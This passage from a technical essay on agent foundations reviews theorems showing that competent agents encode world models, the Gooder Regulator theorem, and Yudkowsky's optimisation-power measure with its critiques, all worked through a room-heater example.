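They prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

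for any n greater than 1. The bound shrinks as the agent fails less often or achieves deeper goals. It goes to zero with increasing depth for any δ below 1, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it stays within its failure rate on sufficiently deep goals.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose an unreliable heater warms the room by a degree in an hour with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the temperature unchanged. With the heater off, the room cools by a degree an hour. An attempt consists of running the heater for an hour at 19 °C, and it succeeds if the room reaches 20 °C. The room starts at 16 °C, and the agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

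- turn the heater on in the first hour, then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed
- leave the heater off in the first hour, then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed.

The agent can't influence how an attempt turns out, so an optimal agent uses its first action to choose the more likely alternative. If k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so the agent leaves the heater off. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it turns the heater on. An observer who asks about every k from 0 to 10 finds the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would also put the switch at 7, so a finer estimate needs more attempts.

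This goal has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first hour and two for each of the 10 attempts. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the formula bounds the error at 0.205. With 1,000 attempts, the bound falls to about 0.02.

The goals "at most 6 successes", "at most 7" and so on are nested, like the room's five target sets, but this series measures a probability in the environment rather than the goodness of a state.

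A constant response was enough for the golfer's putter and the doorstop, but it fails this test. An agent that always turned the heater on first would do so even when k is 0. It would then need ten failures in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in a million, when it could have been almost certain to succeed.

The theorem is weaker for rare events. Suppose the heater trips its fuse on average once in 1,000 hours of use. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose "no trips in 1,000 hours", which has a probability of 0.37, over "at least one trip", which has a probability of 0.63. The procedure would then estimate that the fuse never trips.

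Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked well. Because these agents planned with explicit learned models, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

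### Why one-step goals reveal so little

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. To have the best chance of reaching 20 °C in the next hour, an agent at 19 °C only has to know which action is more likely to get it there. If it turns the heater on, we learn only that this is at least as likely to work as leaving the heater off. The two probabilities could be 0.7 and 0, or 0.02 and 0.01.

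Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices, even if optimal for all one-step goals, don't constrain any single transition probability. They consider an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the choices. The goals about repeated attempts avoid this problem because they compare an event with its own complement, and changing k changes the odds.

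### Agents that flip coins

The claim that any failure rate below 1 is enough depends on the agent never choosing at random. Suppose an agent flips a coin to decide whether to turn the heater on in the first hour, and then makes its ten attempts. It succeeds half the time for every k, which is at least half the best achievable rate, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5 even though it knows nothing about the heater.

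*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The observer then looks for the k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose one action than the other.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The ten-attempt goal joins 1,024 sequences, one for each possible pattern of successes and failures. His version joins only two, such as "turn the heater on first, then have r successes in a row" and "leave it off first, then have one failure". The agent should prefer three successes in a row (probability 0.343) to one failure (0.3), but one failure to four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices show that the heater's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes proves that the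 error falls in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth n grows, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

### Bets, margins and average regret

A bounded agent has to stay within its failure rate δ on every goal, so one complete failure raises δ to 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead uses average regret over a set of tests, and also allows random choices.

He treats each test as a bet on one of two complementary outcomes. The *margin* m is the amount by which the more likely outcome's probability exceeds 1/2, and w is the probability that the agent bets on the less likely outcome. A wrong bet lowers the chance of success from 1/2 + m to 1/2 − m, so as a fraction of the best achievable success rate the regret is

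δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

A bet on one attempt with the heater has a margin of 0.2, and an agent that always bets on failure has a regret of 0.57. If the heater worked 51 per cent of the time, the margin would be 0.01 and always betting on failure would give a regret of only 0.04. An agent with a regret of 0.05 can therefore bet wrongly at most 9 per cent of the time in the first case, but every time in the second. Low regret is informative only when the tests include bets with clear margins.

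Nayebi applies this to the same kind of repeated attempts that Richens and colleagues use. If the average regret over all transitions and all values of k is at most δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where N is the number of attempts, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any margin between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 1/4, the first two terms are 1.73/√N and 1.5δ̄.

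The term δ̄/c doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows. With an average regret of 0.02, the formula still allows an average error of about 0.03 however many attempts the goals involve. An agent can have low average regret while being completely wrong about a few transitions, and the theorem gives no way to identify them. Someone who cares about one particular transition would need a regret bound for its tests.

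The tests also determine what kind of knowledge the theorems can show an agent has. An agent can achieve many goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, because both directions of causation can produce the same transition probabilities. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) change the environment instead of setting new goals, and prove that an agent with low regret across a large set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

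### When the agent can't see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent has to learn about things it can't observe. Cifuentes proves that his theorem for random policies still holds if the goals concern the real states. With a broken thermometer, an agent could make its first choice and then switch the heater on and off at random until it had made ten attempts at 19 °C. Because there is no deadline, it would eventually achieve the goal, perhaps without knowing it. Its first choice would still have to reflect the heater's reliability. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only observations, since an agent that observes nothing useful then needs no knowledge of the hidden states. The result might also fail if slowness were penalised.

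Nayebi uses bets about future observations. He proves that an agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most tests with clear margins, but that even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities. For example, an agent should make the same bet on a heater that works 60 per cent of the time as on one that works 90 per cent.

One can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average regret on these choices. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01. The method resembles using odds to measure a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, except that the odds here measure how likely an event is rather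 than how good it is.

### What a varying objective forces a regulator to remember

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) connects changing goals to memory. In the theorem, now called the *Gooder Regulator theorem*, a regulator makes an observation, stores some information about it, and only later learns which objective to pursue. It then chooses an action using the stored information and the objective.

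Suppose a controller reads a room's temperature at noon as a whole number from 16 to 23 °C. In the evening it receives a set point, and it must turn the heater on if the noon reading was below the set point and leave it off otherwise. If the set point is always 20 °C, the controller only has to store whether the reading was below 20 °C. If the set point can be any whole number from 17 to 23 °C, any two different readings require different actions for at least one set point, so the controller must store which of the eight temperatures it read. With a uniform baseline, the memory it needs rises from 1 bit to 3 bits, although each objective is still a yes-or-no condition.

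If the thermometer is inaccurate, a reading only makes some temperatures more likely than others. The theorem assumes that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one objective requires different actions. A regulator that stored the same information for both observations would act wrongly after one of them when given that objective. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must therefore store exactly the information in those probabilities. Wentworth attributes this to an information bottleneck, because everything the regulator later uses from its observation must pass through a limited memory.

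Nayebi proves a related result for agents that make mistakes. Suppose a thermostat reads 19 °C, and the heater has an 80 per cent chance of warming the room to 20 °C if the window is closed but a 20 per cent chance if it is open. The thermostat can't see the window, but earlier readings show whether the temperature has been falling quickly. If it forgets those readings, it has to bet the same way in both cases. When the cases are equally common, its average regret is 0.375, whether it always bets on success, always bets on failure or flips a coin. A lower regret would show that it remembers something that distinguishes the two cases.

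If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than those tests require, their memories must match apart from the labels. This holds only if the tests include a bet with a clear margin for every distinction the memories preserve. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must remember a distinction its goals never test.

### Information without a separate model

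None of these results solves the agent-like structure problem. Wentworth gives no credit to a theorem that shows only that a system behaves as if it had a model, and he rejects any solution that requires an environment without hidden states. For the ten-attempt goal, an agent could look up its first action in a printed list, with the heater off for k from 0 to 6 and on for k from 7 to 10. An observer can work out the heater's reliability from the list, but the list has no separate part that predicts temperatures or searches for plans. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they claim that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

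A commenter on Wentworth's post describes an agent whose world model would be hard to find even by looking inside it. The agent repeatedly samples several possible world models, scores each against the available data, and adjusts its plan a little in proportion to the scores. The plan should end up the same as if the agent had first worked out its beliefs and then planned, but it never stores those beliefs. The commenter suggests that the most computationally efficient version might have to separate modelling from planning, which would be an interesting result if someone could prove it.

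*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that regulator theorems are close to trivial, because an agent that maximises expected utility only has to know how much utility each policy would produce and doesn't need a model of the rest of the environment. A commenter who appears to be Wentworth fully agrees about Conant and Ashby's theorem and at least somewhat agrees about his own.

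The objection is convincing when the objective never changes, but with enough different goals, the values of policies can reveal how the environment works. For example, an agent that knew its chance of getting at most k successes for each k could work out the heater's reliability. The theorems of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues go further by recovering this information from the agent's choices alone and bounding the error when those choices are imperfect.

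### Competent at which goals?

All these measures of competence combine many yes-or-no tests with success rates. They can distinguish an agent that achieves 90 per cent of what is possible from one that achieves 50 per cent, and an agent that handles goals of depth 20 from one that handles only single steps. But within each test, regret, like any success rate, doesn't measure how far an agent missed the goal. It can't distinguish between the two heaters that each failed one day in ten, one at 19 °C and the other at 16 °C.

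Adding the other target sets would distinguish these two failures, but competence at every target set still doesn't determine what an agent should do when it wants the room to be as close as possible to 21 °C. In the earlier choice between 19 °C for certain and an even chance of 21 or 18 °C, the agent should gamble if its goal is exactly 21 °C and take the certain option if its goal is 19 to 23 °C. A competent agent chooses correctly for both goals, but which option its owner should prefer depends on the utility function.

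## How much steering can be measured from an ordering alone?

An ordering and a baseline distribution are enough to give every outcome a score in bits. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed such a score in *Optimization* to measure the power of a mind or anything that works like one, and later explained it more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation has three steps:

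1. Collect all the states that rank at least as high as the actual outcome, including the outcome itself and any ties.
2. Add up their probabilities under the baseline.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

For an outcome x and a baseline Q, the *optimisation power* is therefore

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ Q(y), summed over all states y at least as good as x.

If there are finitely many states, one can count them, which amounts to using a uniform baseline. An outcome scores about 20 bits if only one random try in a million would equal or beat it.

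| | Outcome (°C) | States at least as good (°C) | Baseline probability | Optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 21 | 21 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Controller B | 20 or 22 | 20 to 22 | 3/8 | 1.415 |
| Controller C | 19 | 19 to 23 | 5/8 | 0.678 |
| Controller D | 16 | all eight | 1 | 0 |

The states in the third column form one of the room's nested target sets or, for D, the full set. Each outcome scores the bits for hitting the strictest target it meets, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. The score is different for each of the four controllers, whereas the KL divergence was 3 bits for A, C and D.

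With only two levels, the advantage disappears, because every hit on {20, 21, 22} again scores 1.415 bits and every miss 0.

A high score doesn't require the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost none of the ways to arrange the Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce a vehicle.

Yudkowsky also describes the score as a kind of negative entropy relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a switch in an unknown position will either save or destroy the world, and someone forces it into the safe position. By the second law of thermodynamics, this must release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy hasn't fallen, but entropy relative to the ordering has, because the ordering depends on the switch's position and not on the photon.

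### The unheated room scores more than C

The formula scores a single outcome. For a controller or a baseline with varying outcomes, the natural extension is to average the scores. An unheated room is sometimes at a good temperature by luck, so its average is

(3 + 2 × 1.415 + 2 × 0.678 + 0.415 + 0.193 + 0) / 8 ≈ 0.97 bits.

That is more than C's 0.678. By this measure, turning C on makes things worse, although it raises expected utility from −7.5 to −4.

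A score of zero bits therefore means the worst possible state rather than the absence of steering. The average score without steering depends on how finely the ordering divides the states. If the ordering only separates the good states {20, 21, 22} from the rest, the unheated room averages 0.53 bits. With the six levels, it averages 0.97 bits. If temperature varied continuously and no two states tied, the average would be 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, for any baseline. So a score of 1 bit could be well above or well below the unsteered average, depending on the ordering.

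### Movement up an ordering

Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, generalises the idea by saying that a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two gases that start in separate halves of a container and then mix. If higher-entropy states rank higher, the container is optimising, although no part of it is responsible.

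Altair defines optimisation as movement up the ordering and separately uses bits to measure how much of it has happened. In the same way, we can measure how much of an object there is by its length without defining an object as a thing that has length. The definition requires only an ordering, while the measure also requires a baseline, so a dispute about the baseline affects only the measure.

Altair calls Yudkowsky's score the *absolute optimization* of a state. The *relative optimization* of a change from state x to state y is the score of y minus the score of x. Warming the room from 16 to 19 °C gives 0.678 bits, and warming it from 19 to 21 °C gives another 2.322. Reversing either change gives the same value with a minus sign, and moving between tied states gives 0. Altair compares the absolute score to a voltage, which has meaning only as a difference between two points.

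Some systems move up or down the ordering by themselves. Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) therefore proposes *counterfactual optimization*, which is a trajectory's relative optimization minus the average for a set of starting conditions. Suppose similar unheated rooms all cool from 19 to 16 °C overnight, a relative optimization of −0.678 bits. A heater that holds its room at 19 °C has a relative optimization of 0 but a counterfactual optimization of 0.678 bits.

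Subtracting the unheated room's average of 0.97 bits in the same way gives the original example a proper zero. A then scores 2.03, B 0.44, C −0.30 and D −0.97. C still scores below the unheated room because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. This gives the six levels values of 3, 1.415, 0.678, 0.415, 0.193 and 0, which come from the baseline rather than from anyone's preferences.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that an ordering alone can't settle choices between gambles. Altair's bits can. For example, they favour an even chance of 21 or 19 °C (1.84 bits on average) over 20 °C for certain (1.415 bits). But maximising their average is just maximising a reward. The same difficulty arises over time, even without chance. One can rank a trajectory by its best, worst, median or final state, but an average needs numbers. Numbering the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on would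 supply them, but the essay calls this "an unjustified hack". Altair answers that one need not combine the states of a trajectory, because the goodness of later states screens off that of earlier ones. This works if only the final state matters, but for someone who is in the room all day, the earlier temperatures matter too.

### Whose baseline?

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised someone would be by an outcome if they believed no optimisation process was around. Surprise depends on what that person knows. Altair imagines probes landing on a cloud-covered planet and rolling long distances until they gather in clusters. The clusters would greatly surprise an observer who expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed, but not one who knew the surface had huge craters. He accepts that optimisation can't always be measured objectively, because the result depends on what one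 wants to measure it against.

Critics object that this makes optimisation a fact about the observer. The better someone understands an optimiser, the less its results surprise them, so someone who knew everything would apparently find no optimisers.

One reply uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose its owner thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score is the same even if the owner knew the robot would succeed, because the baseline is the chance of a tidy room without the robot. Learning more about the room can increase the score. If the owner learned something that lowered that chance to 1 in a million, the robot would score about 20 bits.

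One can also observe the alternative instead of imagining it, by recording what happens in the messy room with the robot, then setting up the same mess again and recording what happens without the robot.

This answers the objection in its original form, but the score still depends partly on what the observer knows. If the owner knew that the room would be untidy without the robot, the probability would be 0 and the score would be infinite. If the owner knew that a flatmate would tidy it anyway, the score would be 0. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew exactly what would happen without a controller could get only these two scores. Any score in between requires either ignorance or repeated trials under varying conditions. An experiment would need many thousands of runs without the robot to estimate a chance of 1 in 2048.

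Removing the controller can also be harder than leaving a robot in a cupboard. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive on time. If we base the baseline on everything you believe, the turns vary but the car always reaches the airport, so the driver's measured steering is zero. A useful baseline has to leave out the friend's competence and keep the roads and traffic, perhaps by supposing that the friend turns at random. *Selection vs Control* (2019) explains that the problem is general because a controller takes only one path, so an observer has to define the alternatives before judging how small a target it hit.

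*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests using a *reference agent*, such as one that does nothing. Running it in the same environment gives a separate baseline for each time step. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* makes the choice of probabilities part of the problem's definition, so a score without a stated baseline is incomplete. The baseline can include any influence that one doesn't want to count. For example, to measure what AI systems contribute to joint work with human researchers, one would include the researchers' contribution in the baseline.

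Counting states is a particularly poor substitute for a baseline of what would happen without the controller. Suppose an ordering ranks worlds that obey the laws of physics above a vast number of imaginary worlds that break them. If all these worlds count equally, everything that happens gets an enormous score. Measured against the baseline, the score is 0, because physics would hold without the controller too.

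### Equal effort, unequal scores

Another critic imagines two buttons that take the same effort to press. The first produces the best possible world according to your preferences, and the second gives you a taco. Pressing the first might score a vast number of bits, while pressing the second might score hardly any.

The gap depends partly on whether the baseline includes the buttons. If the alternative is that someone presses one of them at random, the best world has a probability of 1/2 and scores only 1 bit. Whoever built the panel would get credit for the rest. The critic considers a similar fix, in which getting a taco counts for more in a desert than in a city full of taco stands, but notes that most of the problem is working out these probabilities.

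One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with a number of bits. In *Optimization* he had suggested measuring intelligence as the bits divided by the resources used. Stuart Armstrong, another critic of the measure, accepted that a foolish king would score higher than a brilliant peasant, because the score describes what a system achieves in its actual position.

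Shane Legg, who had worked on defining machine intelligence, raised a related objection in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space is smooth and slopes towards the target, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if the space has little structure or misleading structure. The relative size of a target therefore doesn't show how hard it is to hit.

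Yudkowsky replied that difficulty, optimisation power and intelligence are three different things. A brilliant enough programmer might find Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as easy to write as a program that lists the Fibonacci numbers. Deep Blue would play just as well. We should therefore compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers, who made a single effort and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. Similarly, people regulate their heartbeat without feeling any effort, although their bodies are optimising continuously.

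He added that a solution looks obvious when it is in one of the first places we would search. If we gave those places more weight in the baseline, the solution would score fewer bits. But the baseline would then include our own intelligence, and what looks obvious to a person can be hard for a machine to find.

Legg wasn't satisfied, and an example from another commenter, Phil Goetz, shows why. The task is to choose a list of integers, each from −500 to 500, that is as close as possible to all zeros. A list of ten zeros scores about 100 bits and a list of a hundred zeros about 1,000, even though the same simple program produces both. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and that such a program is clearly not a powerful mind.

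Dividing the score by resources makes this case worse, since the program uses few resources and still scores highly. Yudkowsky's later definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" excludes the program because it can solve only one kind of problem. But that definition requires performance across many problems, which a single score in bits doesn't measure. Legg's objection therefore succeeds against the claim about minds, though the score still describes one outcome.

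A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) compares two programs. One subtracts numbers, and the other takes any logical formula and finds truth values that make it true, a task for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. If we choose problems for which random guessing is equally likely to succeed at both tasks, the two programs get the same score.

The measure also doesn't explicitly include time or computing resources. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, pointed out that without such limits the best algorithm is usually to check every possibility. The same issue came up under Armstrong's post, where someone replied that the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline. If an exhaustive search runs out of time before it produces anything, it scores 0. The critic largely conceded the point. The same program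 can therefore score differently after ten minutes and after ten years, but that is a problem only if one wants to score the program itself.

### Many bits for a small improvement

Armstrong's own objection in *How to measure optimisation power* is that the measure describes how hard a solution would be to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better. Armstrong says we needn't fear such an AI.

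The room shows the same effect on a small scale. As it warms from 16 to 21 °C, each degree adds more bits than the one before, but less utility.

| Change in temperature (°C) | Bits gained | Utility gained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 17 to 18 | 0.22 | 7 |
| 18 to 19 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 19 to 20 | 0.74 | 3 |
| 20 to 21 | 1.58 | 1 |

The last degree accounts for more than half the bits but only a twenty-fifth of the utility. *The optimization toolbox* proposes using "power" only for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics. By that definition, a heater that warms the room by a degree a minute is most powerful in its last minute, when it adds the least utility.

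Several people replied to Armstrong that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. Suppose the value of a solution ranges from 0 to 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to get 0.99, and a hundred more bits can't add more than 0.01.

The reply is correct, but it concedes that bits don't measure improvement. Another comment describes two investors, one who wants to maximise dollars and one who wants to maximise the logarithm of dollars. They order outcomes the same way, so they get the same number of bits, but they disagree about which gains are tiny.

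*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* claims that calling the quantity "work" seems to dissolve Armstrong's objections. In physics, work is force times distance, and here the distance is the difference in bits between the starting and final states. The new name removes the suggestion that the number describes a general ability, but it doesn't make the last degree of temperature change in the room any more valuable. Ten thousand bits of work could still produce a tiny improvement.

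### Orderings fitted after the fact

As with target sets, we can choose an ordering that puts whatever happened at the top. The score is then −log₂ of the outcome's own baseline probability, which is large whenever there are many possible outcomes. In a continuous space where every exact state has probability 0, the score is infinite. Robin Hanson raised this problem in response to *Optimization*, noting that we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preferences unless we limit which preferences are plausible.

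Altair's draft *Detecting optimization* uses an analogy to coin flips. A fair coin is exactly as likely to give 20 heads in a row as any other particular sequence, but seeing 20 heads makes us suspect that the coin isn't fair. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.999 that the coin is fair and 0.0001 that it always lands heads. A fair coin has about a 1 in a million chance of giving 20 heads in a row, so after seeing them, we should consider it about 105 times as likely that the coin always lands heads as that it is fair.

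After a jumbled sequence, one could likewise propose a coin that always produces it, but there are about a million such coins, one for each possible sequence. If they share a probability of 0.0001 equally, the fair coin is still about 10,000 times as likely as the one that fits the sequence.

An ordering chosen to fit a jumbled outcome explains it perfectly but was very improbable beforehand. Altair assigns prior probabilities to orderings using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Simple orderings get higher probabilities than complicated ones, even if their simplicity isn't obvious. For example, a sequence of heads and tails that matches the binary digits of pi looks random, but a short program can generate it. Altair adds that if an optimiser inside a system contains its own ordering, that ordering's description must be much shorter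 than the whole system's.

Yudkowsky proposes a similar test, in which attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of the preferences and what happens. Suppose controller C is running, and someone suggests its target is 19 °C. Under the baseline, describing each temperature reading takes 3 bits, and so does specifying one target out of eight. A single reading of 19 °C therefore saves nothing. After ten daily readings of 19 °C, the target replaces 30 bits of readings with 3 bits, saving 27 bits minus those needed to explain that the room has a target. Accounting for ten different readings from an unheated room would take an ordering about as long as the record itself.

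We can answer the fitted-ordering objection while accepting that 19 °C can be a target. Ten days of C are good evidence that something holds the room at 19 °C, even though the owner would prefer 21 °C. We still need the owner's ordering to measure how well C serves the owner.

A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser, though. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* supposes that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against optimisation, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without an optimiser. Similarly, if A is the only heater that anyone could have installed in the room, a temperature of 20 °C rules out a working heater, despite scoring 1.415 bits. We need to know how likely the outcome would be with a controller as well as without one.

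Even a persistent pattern might have a simpler explanation than a goal. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always lands heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. "The room is always at 19 °C" is as short as "the heater aims for 19 °C", and both predict the same record. Goals become useful in an explanation when disturbances make the intermediate steps hard to predict but leave the final outcome predictable. Flint bases his definition of optimisation on this feature. If someone opens a window and the room returns to 19 °C, the heater probably aims for that temperature. The ordering and the baseline contain no information about what would happen after such a disturbance.

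## What does a utility function add to the measurement?

Averaging Yudkowsky's bits gives every state a value that comes from the baseline. With a utility function, the values come from preferences instead, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), Altair gives an example with five states, ranked from worst to best as a, b, c, d and e. An agent in state c must choose between two gambles. The first leads to b with probability 0.3 and to d with probability 0.7, while the second leads to a with probability 0.4 and to e with probability 0.6. The ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better, because the first is more likely to reach at least d (0.7 against 0.6) but can't reach e.

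Suppose the utilities run from 0 at a to 1 at e. If they are evenly spaced, both gambles are worth 0.6. Raising the utility of d from 0.75 to 0.9 makes the gamble on b and d worth 0.705, and lowering it to 0.6 makes that gamble worth 0.495. Such changes don't affect the number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If the five states are equally likely under the baseline, the gamble on a and e always scores higher, with 1.39 bits against 1.02 for the gamble on b and d.

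### Do only agents need utilities?

Altair concludes that utilities belong to the theory of agents, not the theory of optimisation. An agent can foresee that an action might turn out in several ways, so it needs to know how much better e is than d. An optimisation process only has to move up an ordering. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to reduce an error, never compares gambles. Neither does natural selection, in which random mutations arise and some die out.

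Other commenters doubted that this is what distinguishes agents. One pointed out that an agent can act without deciding which gamble is better, for example by choosing at random. Another noted that gradient descent counts as an agent under an existing definition of agents as systems "moved by reasons". Altair replied that he uses the word differently. A third argued that having a utility function can't distinguish agents from anything else, because one can attribute a trivial utility function to any object.

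A fourth commenter suggested weighting the states of a simple physical system by how often it ends up in them. If a ball rolling down a hill lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. The commenter admitted that using the same utilities to measure how well the ball optimises would be circular. Altair answered that he works only with deterministic systems, in which nothing happens "more often" than anything else.

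Altair may well be right that a definition of optimisation doesn't need utilities, but a measurement does, because the person comparing two controllers faces gambles even if the controllers don't. Heater C can hold a room at 19 °C without a utility function, but its owner can't say whether the result is better than an unheated room without knowing how much better 19 °C is than 16 °C.

### A better result with fewer bits

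MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a counterexample in which optimisation power and expected utility rank two actions differently. Three states are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle state, and the other produces the worst or the best with equal probability.

| | Expected utility | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
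| Always the middle state | 3 | log₂(3/2) = 0.585 |
| Worst or best, probability 1/2 each | 2 | ½ log₂ 3 = 0.792 |

The action with the higher expected utility has the lower score. If the middle state had a utility of 1, the expected utilities would be 1 and 2, and the two columns would put the actions in the same order, although the bits would not change. In bits, the middle state is 37 per cent of the way from worst to best, so the columns conflict whenever its utility is more than halfway between the worst and best utilities.

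*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the intuition that the second-best outcome of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. A measure based only on the ordering of outcomes cannot reflect this difference.

### Seven conditions for a measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then ask what a measure that uses utilities should look like. It takes a baseline distribution Q, an achieved distribution P and a utility function u, and gives a number. They want it to satisfy seven conditions:

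1. *Continuity.* A small change in either distribution or in the utilities changes the measure only a little.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If P and Q have the same expected utility, the measure is 0.
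5. *Strict monotonicity.* With the baseline fixed, higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. *Convex-linearity.* If a coin flip decides which of two controllers runs, the score is the average of their separate scores, weighted by the chances of each.
7. *Interesting and not weird.* The measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach from utilities directly, and it shouldn't behave strangely.

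Scaling and translation matter because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has an arbitrary unit and zero point. Conditions 4 and 5 together make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Convex-linearity makes the score of a distribution an average of the scores for single outcomes, just as entropy is an average of the information, in bits, from single outcomes.

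Yudkowsky's score, averaged over outcomes, satisfies conditions 2, 3 and 6. It fails condition 5 in the three-state example, and condition 4 because an unheated room averages 0.97 bits. It also isn't continuous. If the owner's utility for 18 °C gradually rose to equal the utility for 19 °C, C's score would stay at 0.678 bits until the two tied, then drop at once to 0.415.

One reader objected to strict monotonicity with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint for less money. Strict monotonicity gives the job a higher score, even though the robbery may be harder to get away with. The reply was that one might want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Yudkowsky and Legg also disagreed over whether a measure of steering should reflect the difficulty of a result. Strict monotonicity ranks results by desirability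 instead.

Another commenter argued that no measure could have a universal scale, because such a scale would let us compare agents with different goals. Suppose two identical agents receive different tasks, one easy and one impossible. They might score equally because they have the same abilities, or the one that succeeds might score higher. MacDermott answered that the agent with the easy task would probably score higher. He agreed that such comparisons can be unfair, but didn't see why this would rule out a measure that doesn't depend on the unit and zero point of one particular utility function.

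### Six conditions leave only a scale

Conditions 1 to 6 almost completely determine the measure. To see why, fix the baseline Q and the utility function u.

1. Every achieved distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes. By convex-linearity, its score is therefore the average of v(x), where v(x) is the score for producing state x for certain.
2. By strict monotonicity, the average of v ranks controllers exactly as expected utility does. Only rescaled and shifted versions of u do this, so v(x) = k·u(x) + m for some positive k and some m.
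3. By condition 4, a controller that leaves the baseline unchanged scores 0, so m is −k times the expected utility of the baseline.

The measure is therefore

k × (expected utility of P − expected utility of Q).

The factor k can depend on Q and u but not on P. It has to halve when every utility doubles, stay the same when a constant is added to every utility, and vary continuously. Any k with these properties gives a measure that satisfies all six conditions.

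The score can be continuous only if we exclude utility functions that value all states equally. If we shrink the room's utilities towards zero, condition 2 keeps A's score constant. But once every utility is zero, condition 4 requires a score of 0, so the score has to jump.

Choosing k only sets the unit. One can divide the gain by the difference between the best and worst utilities, which is 25 in the room. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two other units: the standard deviation of utility under the baseline (8.26 here) and the largest possible gain (7.5 here).

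| | Gain in expected utility | Divided by the full range | Divided by the standard deviation | Divided by the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 7.5 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1 |
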